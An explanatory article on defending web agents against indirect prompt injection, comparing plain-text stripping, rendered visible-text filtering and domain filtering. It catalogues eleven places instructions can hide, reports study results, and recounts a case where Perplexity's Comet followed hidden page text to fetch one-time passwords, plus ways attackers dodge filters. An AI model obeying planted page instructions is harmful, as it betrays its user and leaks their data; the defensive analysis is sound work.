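# Plain text, rendering and domain filtering as defences against prompt injection in web pages

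## How a web page reaches an AI agent and where instructions can hide in it

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows them instead of its user's request. The attack matters most for web agents, which are programs in which a large language model opens pages, reads them and then acts, for instance by clicking a button, filling in a form or sending a message. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave an early systematic account of the danger. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application lets a model retrieve outside text. An attacker then needs no access to the system and only has to leave text where the system will find it. In one of their tests, the Bing Chat sidebar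 in Microsoft's Edge browser read the page the user had open, and text hidden from the user on that page affected the model.

Developers can try to deal with such text before the model reads it. Plain-text stripping removes a page's HTML markup, leaving text or Markdown. It is fast and takes little computation because it does not work out how the page looks. Rendering loads the page in a browser engine, which applies the styles and layout and runs the scripts. A visible-text filter can then remove any text a person could not have seen, or the model can receive a picture of the page. Domain filtering uses a site's name, reputation or category to decide whether the agent may open the site or send data to it, and leaves the content unchanged. Developers can list the only sites the agent may use (an allowlist) or the sites it may not use (a blocklist).

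### From the server to the screen

When an agent's software requests a web page, such as the page for a kettle in an online shop, the shop's server sends back an HTTP response in two parts. The first part is the headers, which are short lines that each contain a name and a value. They specify what type of file follows and how long the receiving program may keep a copy, among other things. The second part is the HTML source, which contains the page's text between tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links. It also contains comments, scripts and attributes inside the tags.

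A simple fetching program stops once it has the text file, without running any scripts or drawing the page. *Populating the page*, a guide on the web developer reference site MDN, describes the steps a browser takes next, in order. The browser parses the HTML into the DOM, a tree of elements that follows the nesting of the tags, and parses the style rules into a second tree. Scripts can then add, change or delete elements in the DOM. If the shop loads its customer reviews by script, the HTML source contains no reviews, so a program that doesn't run the script never receives them.

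The browser maintains an accessibility tree alongside the DOM. This tree is a structured description of the page for screen readers and similar aids. An entry in it can have a name, a description, a role and a state, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. For example, a box on the kettle page might have the role "checkbox", the name "Gift wrap" and the state "unchecked".

To draw the page, the browser combines the DOM and the styles into a render tree, which leaves out content that won't be displayed, such as the document's head, which holds the title and metadata, and any element with the style rule display:none. web.dev's *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* also lists script tags and meta tags as examples. Elements with visibility:hidden are invisible but stay in the render tree because they still take up space. The browser then calculates the size and position of every box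 and fills in the pixels.

A passage can survive all these steps and still be invisible to a person. The browser lays out and paints white words on a white background like any others. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. They had to test visibility separately, so they loaded each page in Chrome running without a window, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, and located the text in the DOM. They then checked its size, position and contrast with the background, and whether another element covered it.

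### What the model receives

An agent's designers can tap this process at any stage. The form in which the model finally receives the page is the page view.

| Page view | Where it comes from | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | The server's reply | Headers and the full HTML source | Anything scripts add later; the look of the page |
| HTML | The source, or the DOM after scripts have run | Text, tags, attributes, comments | Headers; the look, unless software adds layout data |
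| Plain text | HTML without its markup | The words, in source order | The signs of what a passage was for and whether a browser would show it |
| Markdown | HTML turned into a light notation | The words, plus headings, lists and links | Most attributes and all styling |
| Accessibility tree | The browser's description for screen readers | Roles, names, descriptions and states | Most styling and layout; anything a script draws on a blank canvas |
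| Screenshot | The painted page | Colours, positions, overlaps, pictures | The structure underneath; whatever lies outside the captured area |

Length is a major reason to choose one format over another. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on WorkArena, a set of office tasks such as ordering items and filling in forms. The model took in about 56,700 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) per step when the page came as HTML, and about 6,700 when it came as an accessibility tree. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a text box for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. In the side-by-side samples in *TimeWarp* (2026), the top of a wiki page appears as nested tags in HTML and as short lines, such as a link followed by its name, in the tree. Some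 systems use a format between the two. *WEBSERV* (2025), a training environment for web agents, uses HTML without script and style tags and keeps only a fixed list of attributes.

Stronger models completed more WorkArena tasks from HTML than from the more compact accessibility tree. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of the tasks from HTML and 55.8% from the tree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.0% and 52.4%. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b did better with the tree, completing 46.4% of the tasks compared with 27.6% from HTML. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that capable models use the layout information in the HTML, while weaker ones make mistakes with long inputs and refer to elements that do not exist. Designers using stronger models therefore have a reason to send more of the page, but a fuller view also has more places where an instruction can be hidden.

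Two agents that read the accessibility tree may still get different text, because a program first has to write the tree out as lines. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common method, which skips entries with no accessible content and prints an identifier, role, name and value for each of the rest. Its own version also adds the web address of any image or link that has no name. Site owners also affect the text. Vardanyan notes that many leave buttons unlabelled, and that a tree may not show which of two overlapping dialogs is on top.

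Agent products differ in which representation of a page they mainly use. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI work primarily from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, works from the DOM, and the WebSurfer agent in the AutoGen framework works from the accessibility tree. A screenshot agent may have to scroll to find a button that a DOM agent already has in its input, but the DOM agent's input may also include text that no human visitor would see.

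### Instructions and data in one stream

Whichever view the designers choose, its content ends up next to the user's request. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop inside a browser agent. At each step the model either reports back to the user or calls a tool, such as one that opens or reads a page. The browsing software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model considers when choosing its next step. Untrusted text can enter with any of these results, and a complex task may produce dozens or even hundreds of them.

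Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers removed it. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a redesign that became standard in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel. Databases have a comparable remedy for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands through an ordinary input field. The database engine handles a visitor's input to a parameterised query as a value, whatever it contains.

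In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such remedy. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates text it should obey from text it should only consult. Developers can train a model to favour one kind of text or mark the other kind as data. David C thinks these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be as fixable as SQL injection.

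Developers tag each part of the input so that the model can tell the user's words from the output of a tool, which it should consult but never obey. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how this tagging fails. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When tested on planted instructions, the classifiers detected the role that the text imitated, whatever its real tag was, so text on a web page can gain a user's authority by sounding like a user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the model confused these roles least and 70% where it confused them most.

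### A kettle page with eleven carriers

A carrier is the part of a page that holds a planted instruction. To compare the defences fairly, suppose that the kettle page contains the same instruction in eleven different carriers. Any AI system that reads the page is told to include the word "marmalade" in its answer. Obeying the instruction is harmless and easy to detect, since there is no other reason for a summary of a kettle to mention marmalade.

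1. A custom HTTP header. Besides the standard headers, a server may send others that its operators have made up. Sites use them for debugging details or notes on caching, and browsers do not display them on the page.
2. An HTML comment. Developers leave notes for one another in the source, for example to mark where a template begins.
3. Structured data for search engines. Shops add a block of machine-readable facts, often in a format called JSON-LD. From it a search engine can show price, availability and review ratings in its results, as Google's *Introduction to Product structured data* explains. The block sits apart from the code for the visible page, though Google's *Set up structured data for Merchant Center* requires its values to match what customers see.
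4. A meta description. This is a sentence or two in the head of the document that sums up the page. Search engines may print it under the link.
5. An element with display:none. The rule keeps text in the page but off the screen until a visitor needs it. The kettle's delivery terms might wait behind a tab in this way, and the spam policies that Google sets for web search accept tabs and fold-out panels.
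6. White text on a white background. The same policies list this as an abuse, along with text positioned off-screen or shrunk to size zero. It has hardly any honest use, but it does arise by accident, for instance when a white caption lies over a dark photo and the photo fails to load.
7. An image's alt text. This is a written description of a picture. Screen readers speak it aloud, and browsers show it when the picture does not load.
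8. An aria-label. This attribute gives a screen reader a name for an element whose visible content explains little. In the form that Vardanyan reproduces, sighted visitors see an asterisk, and the label reads "Required question".
9. Invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character in computer text a number, includes some characters with no visible shape. They join several emoji into one, control how letters connect in Persian, and spell out the region codes behind the flags of Scotland and Wales. A message in such characters takes up no visible space, yet its codes remain in the text.
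10. A visible customer review. Here the instruction stands in plain sight among remarks on how fast the kettle boils.
11. Words inside a photo. Product photos often show lettering on the box or the rating plate. The letters exist only as pixels, so a model must process the image to read them. Greshake and colleagues already named images as a possible hiding place in 2023.

The carriers differ in who can use them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who owns a site, or has taken it over, from one who only posts on an honest site. The first can use all eleven. Someone with only a customer account can write a review, put invisible characters in it and perhaps attach a photo, which lets them use carriers 9, 10 and 11 on an honest shop's site. A marketplace seller may be able to use more carriers if the platform copies product descriptions into the page's metadata and structured data.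 Most of the carriers have been used on live sites, where Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in headers, comments, structured data, meta tags, hidden elements and alt text.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually score attacks and defences by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model or agent followed the planted instruction. If an agent summarises the kettle page 200 times and mentions marmalade in 14 of the summaries, the rate is 7%.

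Experiments define a successful attack differently. Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages, then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted text instead. Ye and colleagues, in one of their agent experiments, counted an attack as successful only if the agent had uploaded a private file to a remote server. A model can fail the first test often and the second almost never, so the two success rates are not comparable.

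An attack success rate can also be low because the agent is incompetent. Some of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues used were too long for some of the models, and a run that ends in an error does not count as a successful attack. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site succeeded in 9 of 104 trials (8.7%) when the model received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) when it also received a screenshot, a difference well within chance. The agent's benign utility, a measure of how well it did its proper job, was only 12.5% with the tree alone and 8.6% with the screenshot added. An agent that seldom finishes its own task may also fail to carry out an attacker's.

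The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Many tests use a fixed set, but a real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, which is revised in response to the defence or the agent's behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human attackers routinely reached success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

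## The case for stripping pages to plain text

Plain-text stripping uses the fewest resources of the defences because it needs only one request to the server. A browser that opens the kettle page also requests the page's photos, fonts, style sheets and scripts, often from other companies' servers. Each of those requests is egress, meaning data that leaves the agent's system, and reveals at least that someone has opened the page. The scripts then run in the browser, where they can react to what the agent does. A stripping program never runs them. Readability, the library behind Firefox's reader view, can work in the same way. According to Mozilla's *Readability.js*, outside a browser the library needs another program, such as jsdom, to build the DOM. By default jsdom runs no scripts and loads no remote files, and Mozilla strongly recommends keeping those defaults.

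Stripping also removes most of the places where instructions turn up on live sites. Of the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, 1,996 in structured data, 675 in comments and 221 in page titles and meta tags. A program that keeps only the text of the page's body drops all of these, 70% of the total, without having to recognise them as attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording them. But the headers inflate that figure, because few fetching tools would have shown them to a model anyway. Outside the headers, the program would drop 2,892 of 7,500 instructions, or 39%. The other 4,608 were in ordinary HTML elements, which also hold the page's real content.

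### Tools that already work this way

Several current assistants and agents fetch pages without rendering them. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that developers can add to applications built on Claude. It retrieves a page's text and does not support sites that build their content with JavaScript. With the newer version, Claude can also write code to filter the text before reading it, mainly to save tokens.

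Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a second model to read web pages. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the WebFetch tool converts HTML to Markdown and gives the result to a small, fast model, along with a description of what to look for. Claude usually receives only that model's answer, not the page. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design" and warns that the answer may omit something because the request did not cover it. This limits how much planted text reaches Claude, but the small model still reads all of it, and an instruction that misleads the small model can distort its answer.

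The agent software OpenClaw has a similar tool. According to OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, the tool sends a plain request, runs Readability on the reply and returns Markdown or, if asked, plain text. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, has an example server that fetches pages and converts their HTML to Markdown, according to the protocol's *Fetch MCP Server*. The packages listed in its *mcp-server-fetch* include readabilipy, which makes Readability available in Python, and the converter markdownify.

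These tools work poorly on pages that scripts assemble. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, an independent test, a long programming tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and the placeholder for a drop-down menu. The instructions for each programming language were missing because the page needed JavaScript to load them. ToolRegistry Hub's *web fetch tool* strips the page first and opens a headless browser, one that runs without a window, only if the stripped text is insufficient. This gives site owners some control over the defence, since a page with almost no text until its scripts run will make the tool render it.

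### The steps and the carriers they remove

**Dropping the headers.** The fetching program passes on only the body of the reply, without the headers. This removes carrier 1, the custom HTTP header. A tool may still report some facts about the reply. OpenClaw, for example, returns the final web address, and a site that redirects the request controls the text of that address.

The program parses the HTML and discards the comments, scripts, styles and head, which are not page text. On the kettle page, this removes the HTML comment (carrier 2), the structured data in a script tag (carrier 3) and the meta description (carrier 4).

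Developers can do most of this with a single method, get_text(), in the Python library Beautiful Soup. By default, the method ignores comments, processing instructions and style sheets, according to an exchange on Launchpad, the library's bug tracker. Richardson (2021), the library's author, writes in a change note that it has also left out the contents of script and template tags since version 4.9.0.

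Two things can still get through. The first is the page's title, which is in the head but is kept by get_text(), as the first example in Beautiful Soup's documentation shows. Titles are a rare carrier, but Khodayari and colleagues found eight planted instructions in them. The second is the contents of script tags, depending on the parser, the component that turns HTML into a tree. Beautiful Soup can use several parsers, and one of them, html5lib, does not label the contents of script tags as scripts. With html5lib, get_text() would treat the kettle's structured data as ordinary text, and carrier 3 would survive.

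**Dropping attributes.** Alt text (7), aria-labels (8) and link addresses are attributes inside tags, so they disappear when the program keeps only the text between tags. The words inside the photo (carrier 11) don't reach the agent either, because a text-only tool never downloads the photo. But the agent also loses honest image descriptions and the names of buttons that show only an icon, and it can't follow links from this output. In the example from Beautiful Soup, three links to pages about three sisters become the words "Elsie", "Lacie" and "Tillie".

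**Extracting the main content.** Readability tries to keep the part of a page that looks like an article and remove menus, advertisements and footers. It relies partly on the names developers give to blocks of the page. A name containing "comment", "replies" or "sidebar" makes a block more likely to be removed, while "article" or "main" can prevent its removal. The planted review (10) could therefore be removed if the shop calls its review section "comments" but kept if the shop calls it "customer-reviews". Any protection is accidental, and an attacker who runs the site can choose the names. A shopper who asks an agent whether the kettle is good probably also wants it to consider the reviews.

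Readability also looks for signs that an element is hidden, such as a hidden attribute or a display:none rule written on the element itself, which catches some forms of carrier 5. However, it can reintroduce carriers 3 and 4 if a tool passes its metadata to the model. Besides the article, it returns a title, a byline and an excerpt, which may be the page's own description. Mozilla notes that the library prefers structured data for this metadata unless a developer disables this. OpenClaw, for example, returns a title of up to 256 characters.

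Some tools skip this step. In the independent test of Claude's web fetch tool, Claude estimated that the first 60–65% of one short documentation page was navigation text.

**Converting to Markdown.** This step removes none of the carriers left by the earlier steps, and it can restore one. Markdown's image notation includes alt text, so a converter that writes out images can return carrier 7 to the page. Its link notation includes addresses, which help an agent navigate but give an attacker another place to put words. OpenClaw removes link addresses only in its text mode, and Markdown is the default.

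Some tools, such as Anthropic's WebFetch, now request Markdown in preference to HTML from each server, so that a site with a Markdown version can send it directly. The output is shorter and cleaner, but the site's owner has prepared it for machines, and nothing guarantees that it matches the page people see. A dishonest site could use this for cloaking, which means serving different versions of a page to different visitors.

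**Unicode normalisation.** Invisible characters (9) pass through every step so far because a parser treats them as ordinary text. Normalisation replaces or removes unusual characters so that text has one standard form. A common procedure, NFKC, turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. It leaves many invisible characters unchanged, so a developer has to delete those separately. Deleting them all would damage the emoji and Persian text that rely on some of them.

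Applying every step, without restoring metadata or alt text, removes eight of the eleven carriers. Hidden elements (5), white text on a white background (6) and the visible review (10) can remain.

### Why hidden text comes out as ordinary text

Carriers 5 and 6 survive because a stripping program doesn't work out how the page looks. Suppose the shop gives its delivery terms the class name "panel", and a separate style sheet hides everything in that class. The program never downloads the style sheet, and it discards the class name with the other attributes. This leaves a paragraph in the middle of the product description, with no sign that a browser would have hidden it. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed planted text more often in this flattened form than as HTML.

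Chhabria writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents*, a post for the testing company Promptfoo, that most agent pipelines strip only script and style tags, and that hidden elements got through in nearly every pipeline the company tested. The post gives no success rates, and Promptfoo sells tools for finding this kind of weakness. Still, a pipeline that strips only those tags would leave text in hidden elements for the model to read.

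Developers can catch the simpler cases of hidden text without a browser. OpenClaw drops text when it recognises a hiding style written on the element itself, such as a width or height of zero. An attacker can avoid that check by moving the rule to a style sheet. White text is even harder to catch, because the program would have to know the colours of both the letters and the background, which may come from different rules. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 instructions concealed by colour or low contrast, but only 281 concealed by display:none or visibility:hidden.

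### Sanitisers and disagreeing parsers

An HTML sanitiser, which turns untrusted HTML into HTML that is safe to display, does not necessarily close this gap. Sanitisers such as DOMPurify exist mainly to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script on a page runs in other visitors' browsers. A hidden paragraph of plain English poses no such risk. A copy of DOMPurify's code on a Trend Micro help site permits the attributes alt, class, href and hidden. A sanitiser with those permissions removes a script but leaves the planted alt text in carrier 7.

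Readability offers even less protection. Mozilla says the library does not aim to remove unsafe content and recommends running its output through DOMPurify, again to prevent script injection. Mozilla also says in its security policy that some scripting input may remain after processing, and that it is unlikely to treat this as a security flaw. Developers who put Readability in front of a language model are using a tool designed for comfortable reading as a security filter.

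Parsers can also interpret the same HTML differently. Much of the web's HTML contains mistakes, and each parser repairs them in its own way. In an example from the Beautiful Soup documentation, a link is followed by a stray closing tag for a paragraph. Python's built-in parser and lxml ignore the stray tag, but html5lib, which follows the HTML5 standard, adds an opening tag to match it. If a tag contains the same attribute twice, Python's built-in parser keeps the last value by default, while lxml and html5lib keep the first.

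These differences between parsers can change whether a passage counts as text. A Launchpad bug report describes a style tag whose contents began with `<!--`, which opens an HTML comment. Python's built-in parser treated the contents as a comment, while lxml treated them as a style sheet. The reply to the report calls get_text() "a bit of a blunt instrument" and attributes lxml's reading to the HTML5 standard.

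The danger is greatest when one program checks the HTML and another reads it. The first may let a passage through as a harmless comment, and the second may parse it as a paragraph. Plain text has an advantage here because it leaves no markup for a later program to reinterpret. The choice of parser still affects what goes into the text. Unless the developer names one, Beautiful Soup uses the best parser installed on the machine, so the same code can produce different text on two computers. The documentation recommends the simple precaution of naming the parser in the code.

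### The OpenRAG-Soc experiment

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measures how much cleaning helps. It introduces OpenRAG-Soc, a test for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to a model along with the question. This setting is simpler than a web agent's because the model only answers and can't click or send anything, but it isolates the step that matters here, in which a program turns untrusted pages into text for a model.

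The collection contains 6,200 social-media-style pages with instructions planted in five carriers: hidden spans (1,330 pages), text that styles move off the screen (1,280), alt text (1,280), ARIA attributes such as aria-label (980) and zero-width characters (1,330). About half of the pages are visible variants and half are hidden or off-screen ones. Every page has a control counterpart. The software splits the pages into short passages and retrieves five for each question by default. Its prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the passages.

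Guo and Wei compared several defences with no defence. Sanitising uses DOMPurify to remove or disarm hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes while keeping visible text. Normalisation applies NFKC and strips control characters. The "all defences" setting also requires every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage and makes the model rewrite any that doesn't. The table shows the attack success rate for each carrier.

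| Carrier | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA attributes | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning works on the carriers it targets and has almost no effect on the others. Sanitising cut attacks through hidden spans by nearly two-thirds, and normalisation reduced attacks through zero-width characters. A developer who installs only one is still exposed to attacks through the other carrier.

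Sanitising hardly changed the result for ARIA attributes. Guo and Wei do not print their DOMPurify rules, but a sanitiser that permits these attributes would produce this pattern. A program that discards every attribute should do better on ARIA attributes and alt text, since neither would reach the model. It would do worse on hidden spans and off-screen text, which it would pass on as ordinary text. The experiment therefore supports cleaning that has rules for hidden elements, and provides less evidence about tools that only delete tags.

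The further fall for hidden spans in the last column, from 12.3% to 5.0%, must come mainly from the citation rule, because normalisation barely affected them. The citation rule changes how the model answers and does not clean the page. Guo and Wei also tested sanitising and normalisation together, but for that combination they report the effects on search quality and usefulness, not the attack success rate for each carrier.

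Sanitising and normalisation had only a small effect on performance. Without any defence, the system took a median of 1,005 milliseconds to answer a question. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds, of which 13 came from processing the pages, and normalisation added 5. In the slowest 5% of cases, sanitising added 154 milliseconds to the original 2,080. With both in place, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points, and the search for relevant passages became very slightly less accurate.

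Guo and Wei then repeated the test on 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, first with the original instructions and then with an adaptive set.

| Defence | Original attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalisation | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitising | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Sanitising prevented 47% of the successful attacks in the original set and 45% in the adaptive one. It was almost as effective when the instructions changed, as one would expect from a defence that ignores wording. However, the test was fairly easy, because the adaptive attacks were largely paraphrases, and Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work. An attacker who knew how the sanitiser worked could move the instruction to a part of the page that it keeps.

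The absolute rates are a limited guide to current agents because the models tested, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-70B, date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The defences ranked in the same order on all four, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single rate. An automatic detector scored the answers, and when people rescored a sample, the average success rate moved by no more than 0.8 percentage points.

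Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that succeeded despite the defences. In 20% of them, the planted instruction resembled the user's request, so the model could follow it while appearing to do its job. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters inside blocks of computer code, where normalisation can miss them. The remaining 49% were commands in the visible text of the page. The citation rule helped most against these, reducing their success by 78%. Sanitising and normalisation are not designed to remove visible sentences in ordinary letters, such as the planted review on the kettle page.

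## The case for rendering the page and keeping only visible text

Most planted instructions are in a page's source but not displayed on the screen, because the attacker wants the model to read them without the user noticing. Once a browser has rendered the page, a filter that keeps only visible text can remove them.

Brave's security team exploited this gap in 2025 using Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Vardanyan recounts that the team hid instructions in a web page, in places such as white text and HTML comments. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the hidden instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. If Comet had read only the visible text, it would not have received the instructions.

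In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) turn this idea into the rule that an agent must not reason over information its user can't perceive. Like stripping, the rule applies however an instruction is worded. It also suits how people currently plant instructions. Of the instructions in HTML elements that Khodayari and colleagues could still find on live pages, 2,703 were invisible and 236 were visible. If attackers have to use visible text, a customer may complain or a moderator may delete it. Rendering also lets the agent read pages that scripts assemble.

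### From the loaded page to the visible text

The program first opens the kettle page in a headless browser and waits for its scripts to run. Scripts can keep adding content indefinitely, so no signal shows that a page is complete, and the developer has to choose a time limit.

The program then visits each text node, meaning each separate piece of text in the DOM. It skips HTTP headers, comments and attributes because they are not text nodes. For each text node, the program gets the browser's computed style, which is the set of values that result from applying all the style sheets. The computed style reflects the rule that hides the delivery terms in the class "panel", a rule that a stripping program misses.

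Hiding an element hides everything inside it, but a paragraph inside a hidden panel can still have an ordinary display value and full opacity. The program therefore has to check the enclosing elements as well.

Khodayari and colleagues used the following tests and thresholds.

| Test | What the program examines | Text counts as hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Display and visibility | The computed style | display is "none" or visibility is "hidden" |
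| Box size | The dimensions of the element's box | Its width or height is 1 pixel or less |
| Clipping | The clip and clip-path rules | A rule cuts the text away |
| Font size | The computed style | It is 1 pixel or less |
| Contrast | The colours of text and background | The ratio is below 4.5 |
| Opacity | The computed style | It is 0 |
| Position | Offsets, and the box's place relative to the window | A large negative offset moves it off the page, or it lies outside the visible window |
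| Covering | Which element is on top, and the stacking order | Another element is in front, or the text has a negative z-index, which puts it behind other layers |

A program can check for covered text by hit-testing. It picks a point inside the text's box and finds the uppermost element there, as the browser does to decide what a mouse click lands on. If that is a different element, it probably covers the text. Hit-testing can wrongly flag visible text under a transparent layer, because the layer still receives clicks. It can also miss text hidden behind a solid picture if a developer has set the picture to ignore clicks.

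### A contrast calculation

The contrast test uses a formula from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. W3C's *Technique G18* gives the steps. Suppose the kettle page has a line of grey text on white, and the grey's red, green and blue values are each 119 out of 255.

1. Divide by 255, which gives 0.4667.
2. Correct for the uneven way in which screens encode brightness. For values above 0.04045, the formula is ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, which gives 0.1845.
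3. Combine the three colours into a relative luminance, L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B. The weights add up to 1, so a grey keeps its value of 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1.
4. Add 0.05 to each luminance and divide the lighter by the darker: 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48.

The line's contrast ratio is below 4.5, so it counts as hidden. Text in a grey of 118 looks the same to the eye, but its ratio is 4.54, so it counts as visible. White text on white has a ratio of exactly 1.

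Both greys are easy to read. W3C designed the threshold to keep text readable for people with 20/40 vision, not to detect invisible text. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.6* starts from a ratio of 3, the accepted minimum for people with normal sight, and multiplies it by 1.5 to allow for the contrast lost by someone with 20/40 vision, which gives 4.5. Text below that ratio is therefore hard for some people to read, but much of it is easy for everyone else.

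This did little harm in the work of Khodayari and colleagues, who applied the threshold to text they had already confirmed as planted instructions, but a filter has to apply it to every sentence on a page. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, tested the home pages of the top million websites and found text below W3C's contrast thresholds on 79.1% of them, with an average of 29.6 instances per page. The 2026 figure was 83.9%, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) reports that four in ten colour pairings fell short of the thresholds in an audit of 240 leading domains. A filter with a contrast limit of 4.5 would delete legitimate text from most of the web's best-known sites.

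A lower contrast limit removes less legitimate text but lets an attacker use a wider range of faint colours. At 1.5, the filter would still catch near-white text on white, but a grey of 210 would pass with a ratio of 1.51. A person could make out that grey but might easily overlook it in a footer. The calculation also needs a known background colour. Behind a caption on a photo, that colour changes from one letter to the next and can't be read from the style rules.

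### The Cognitive Firewall

Lan and Kaul built a filter of this kind as the first of three layers in a defence for browser agents. The filter runs as a Chrome extension on the user's computer. The second layer is a larger model in the cloud that looks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. The third layer blocks any action that breaks a fixed policy.

In the published algorithm, the extension visits each text node and reads the computed style of its parent element. It blocks the request if the opacity is below 0.1 or the font size is close to zero. Otherwise it uses Gemini Nano, a small model built into Chrome, to check whether the text is malicious. A single failure stops the whole request, so one harmless tooltip with zero opacity would block a page. It would be less disruptive to delete the hidden passage and continue.

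Lan and Kaul tested the system on 1,000 samples, about a third of them harmless. With the browser layer alone, 86.9% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the attacks were outside the layer's scope, since 250 used manipulative wording and 188 asked for harmful actions. Another 240 relied on visual hiding, which the layer was meant to catch. It stopped only 89 attacks in all, so it caught at most 37% of the visual ones. One reason may be that some samples put text behind other elements with a negative z-index, which the algorithm doesn't test for.

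The prototype doesn't calculate contrast either, so the white text on the kettle page (carrier 6) would pass its style tests. It doesn't analyse pixels, so it can't read words in images. All three layers together reduced the success rate to 0.88%, but the cloud model and the policy layer accounted for most of the reduction.

In a further test, an attacker who knew the design put each character of an instruction in its own element. The browser layer stopped none of these attacks, while the cloud model, which reassembled the text, stopped 93%. Splitting the text defeats a small model that reads one element at a time, but it should not affect a style test, which judges each element by its appearance.

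The visibility tests built into popular tools are also narrow. *Auto-waiting*, in the documentation for the browser automation library Playwright, defines an element as visible if its box is not empty and its visibility is not "hidden". It explicitly counts elements with zero opacity as visible. Puppeteer's *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* describes a similar test in another such library, whereas Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* lists zero opacity among its examples of invisible content. Both libraries are for people who write scripts to operate pages, and those scripts mainly need to check whether there is something to click.

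*Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes a page cleaner for web automation that removes elements with display:none or visibility:hidden, along with scripts, style sheets and other clutter. It shortens the model's input by up to 85%, so it is useful even without a security threat. On the kettle page, it would remove the hidden element (5) but keep the white text (6).

### Text above the limits and honest text below them

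An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay just above them. Text 2 pixels high passes a font-size limit of 1 pixel, and an opacity of 0.02 passes a test for exactly 0. Text that is small, pale and partly transparent may also pass each test separately and still go unnoticed by readers. A better filter would calculate the combined effect, for example by applying the opacity to the text colour before measuring contrast.

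PDF files have the same problem. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested a filter that had rules for text of near-zero size, text of zero height and hidden layers. The filter removed text hidden in those ways but missed text hidden by other methods. The study concludes that visibility rules can remove some hidden text but do not ensure that the extracted words match the page as drawn. For instance, a font that draws different letters from the ones in the source would pass every test in the table above.

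Raising the thresholds catches more attacks but also deletes more legitimate content. Google has long had to make the same distinction in search. Its spam policies forbid moving text off-screen solely to manipulate search engines, but they accept slideshows, tooltips and text meant only for screen readers. The same style rule may well move both an injected instruction and a note for blind visitors off-screen, and a visibility test can't tell them apart because they differ only in purpose. Lan and Kaul's design exempts aria-labels and content further down the page from its position rule, but treats text shifted 9,999 pixels to the left as malicious. An example in W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* moves an ordinary heading off-screen in much the same way.

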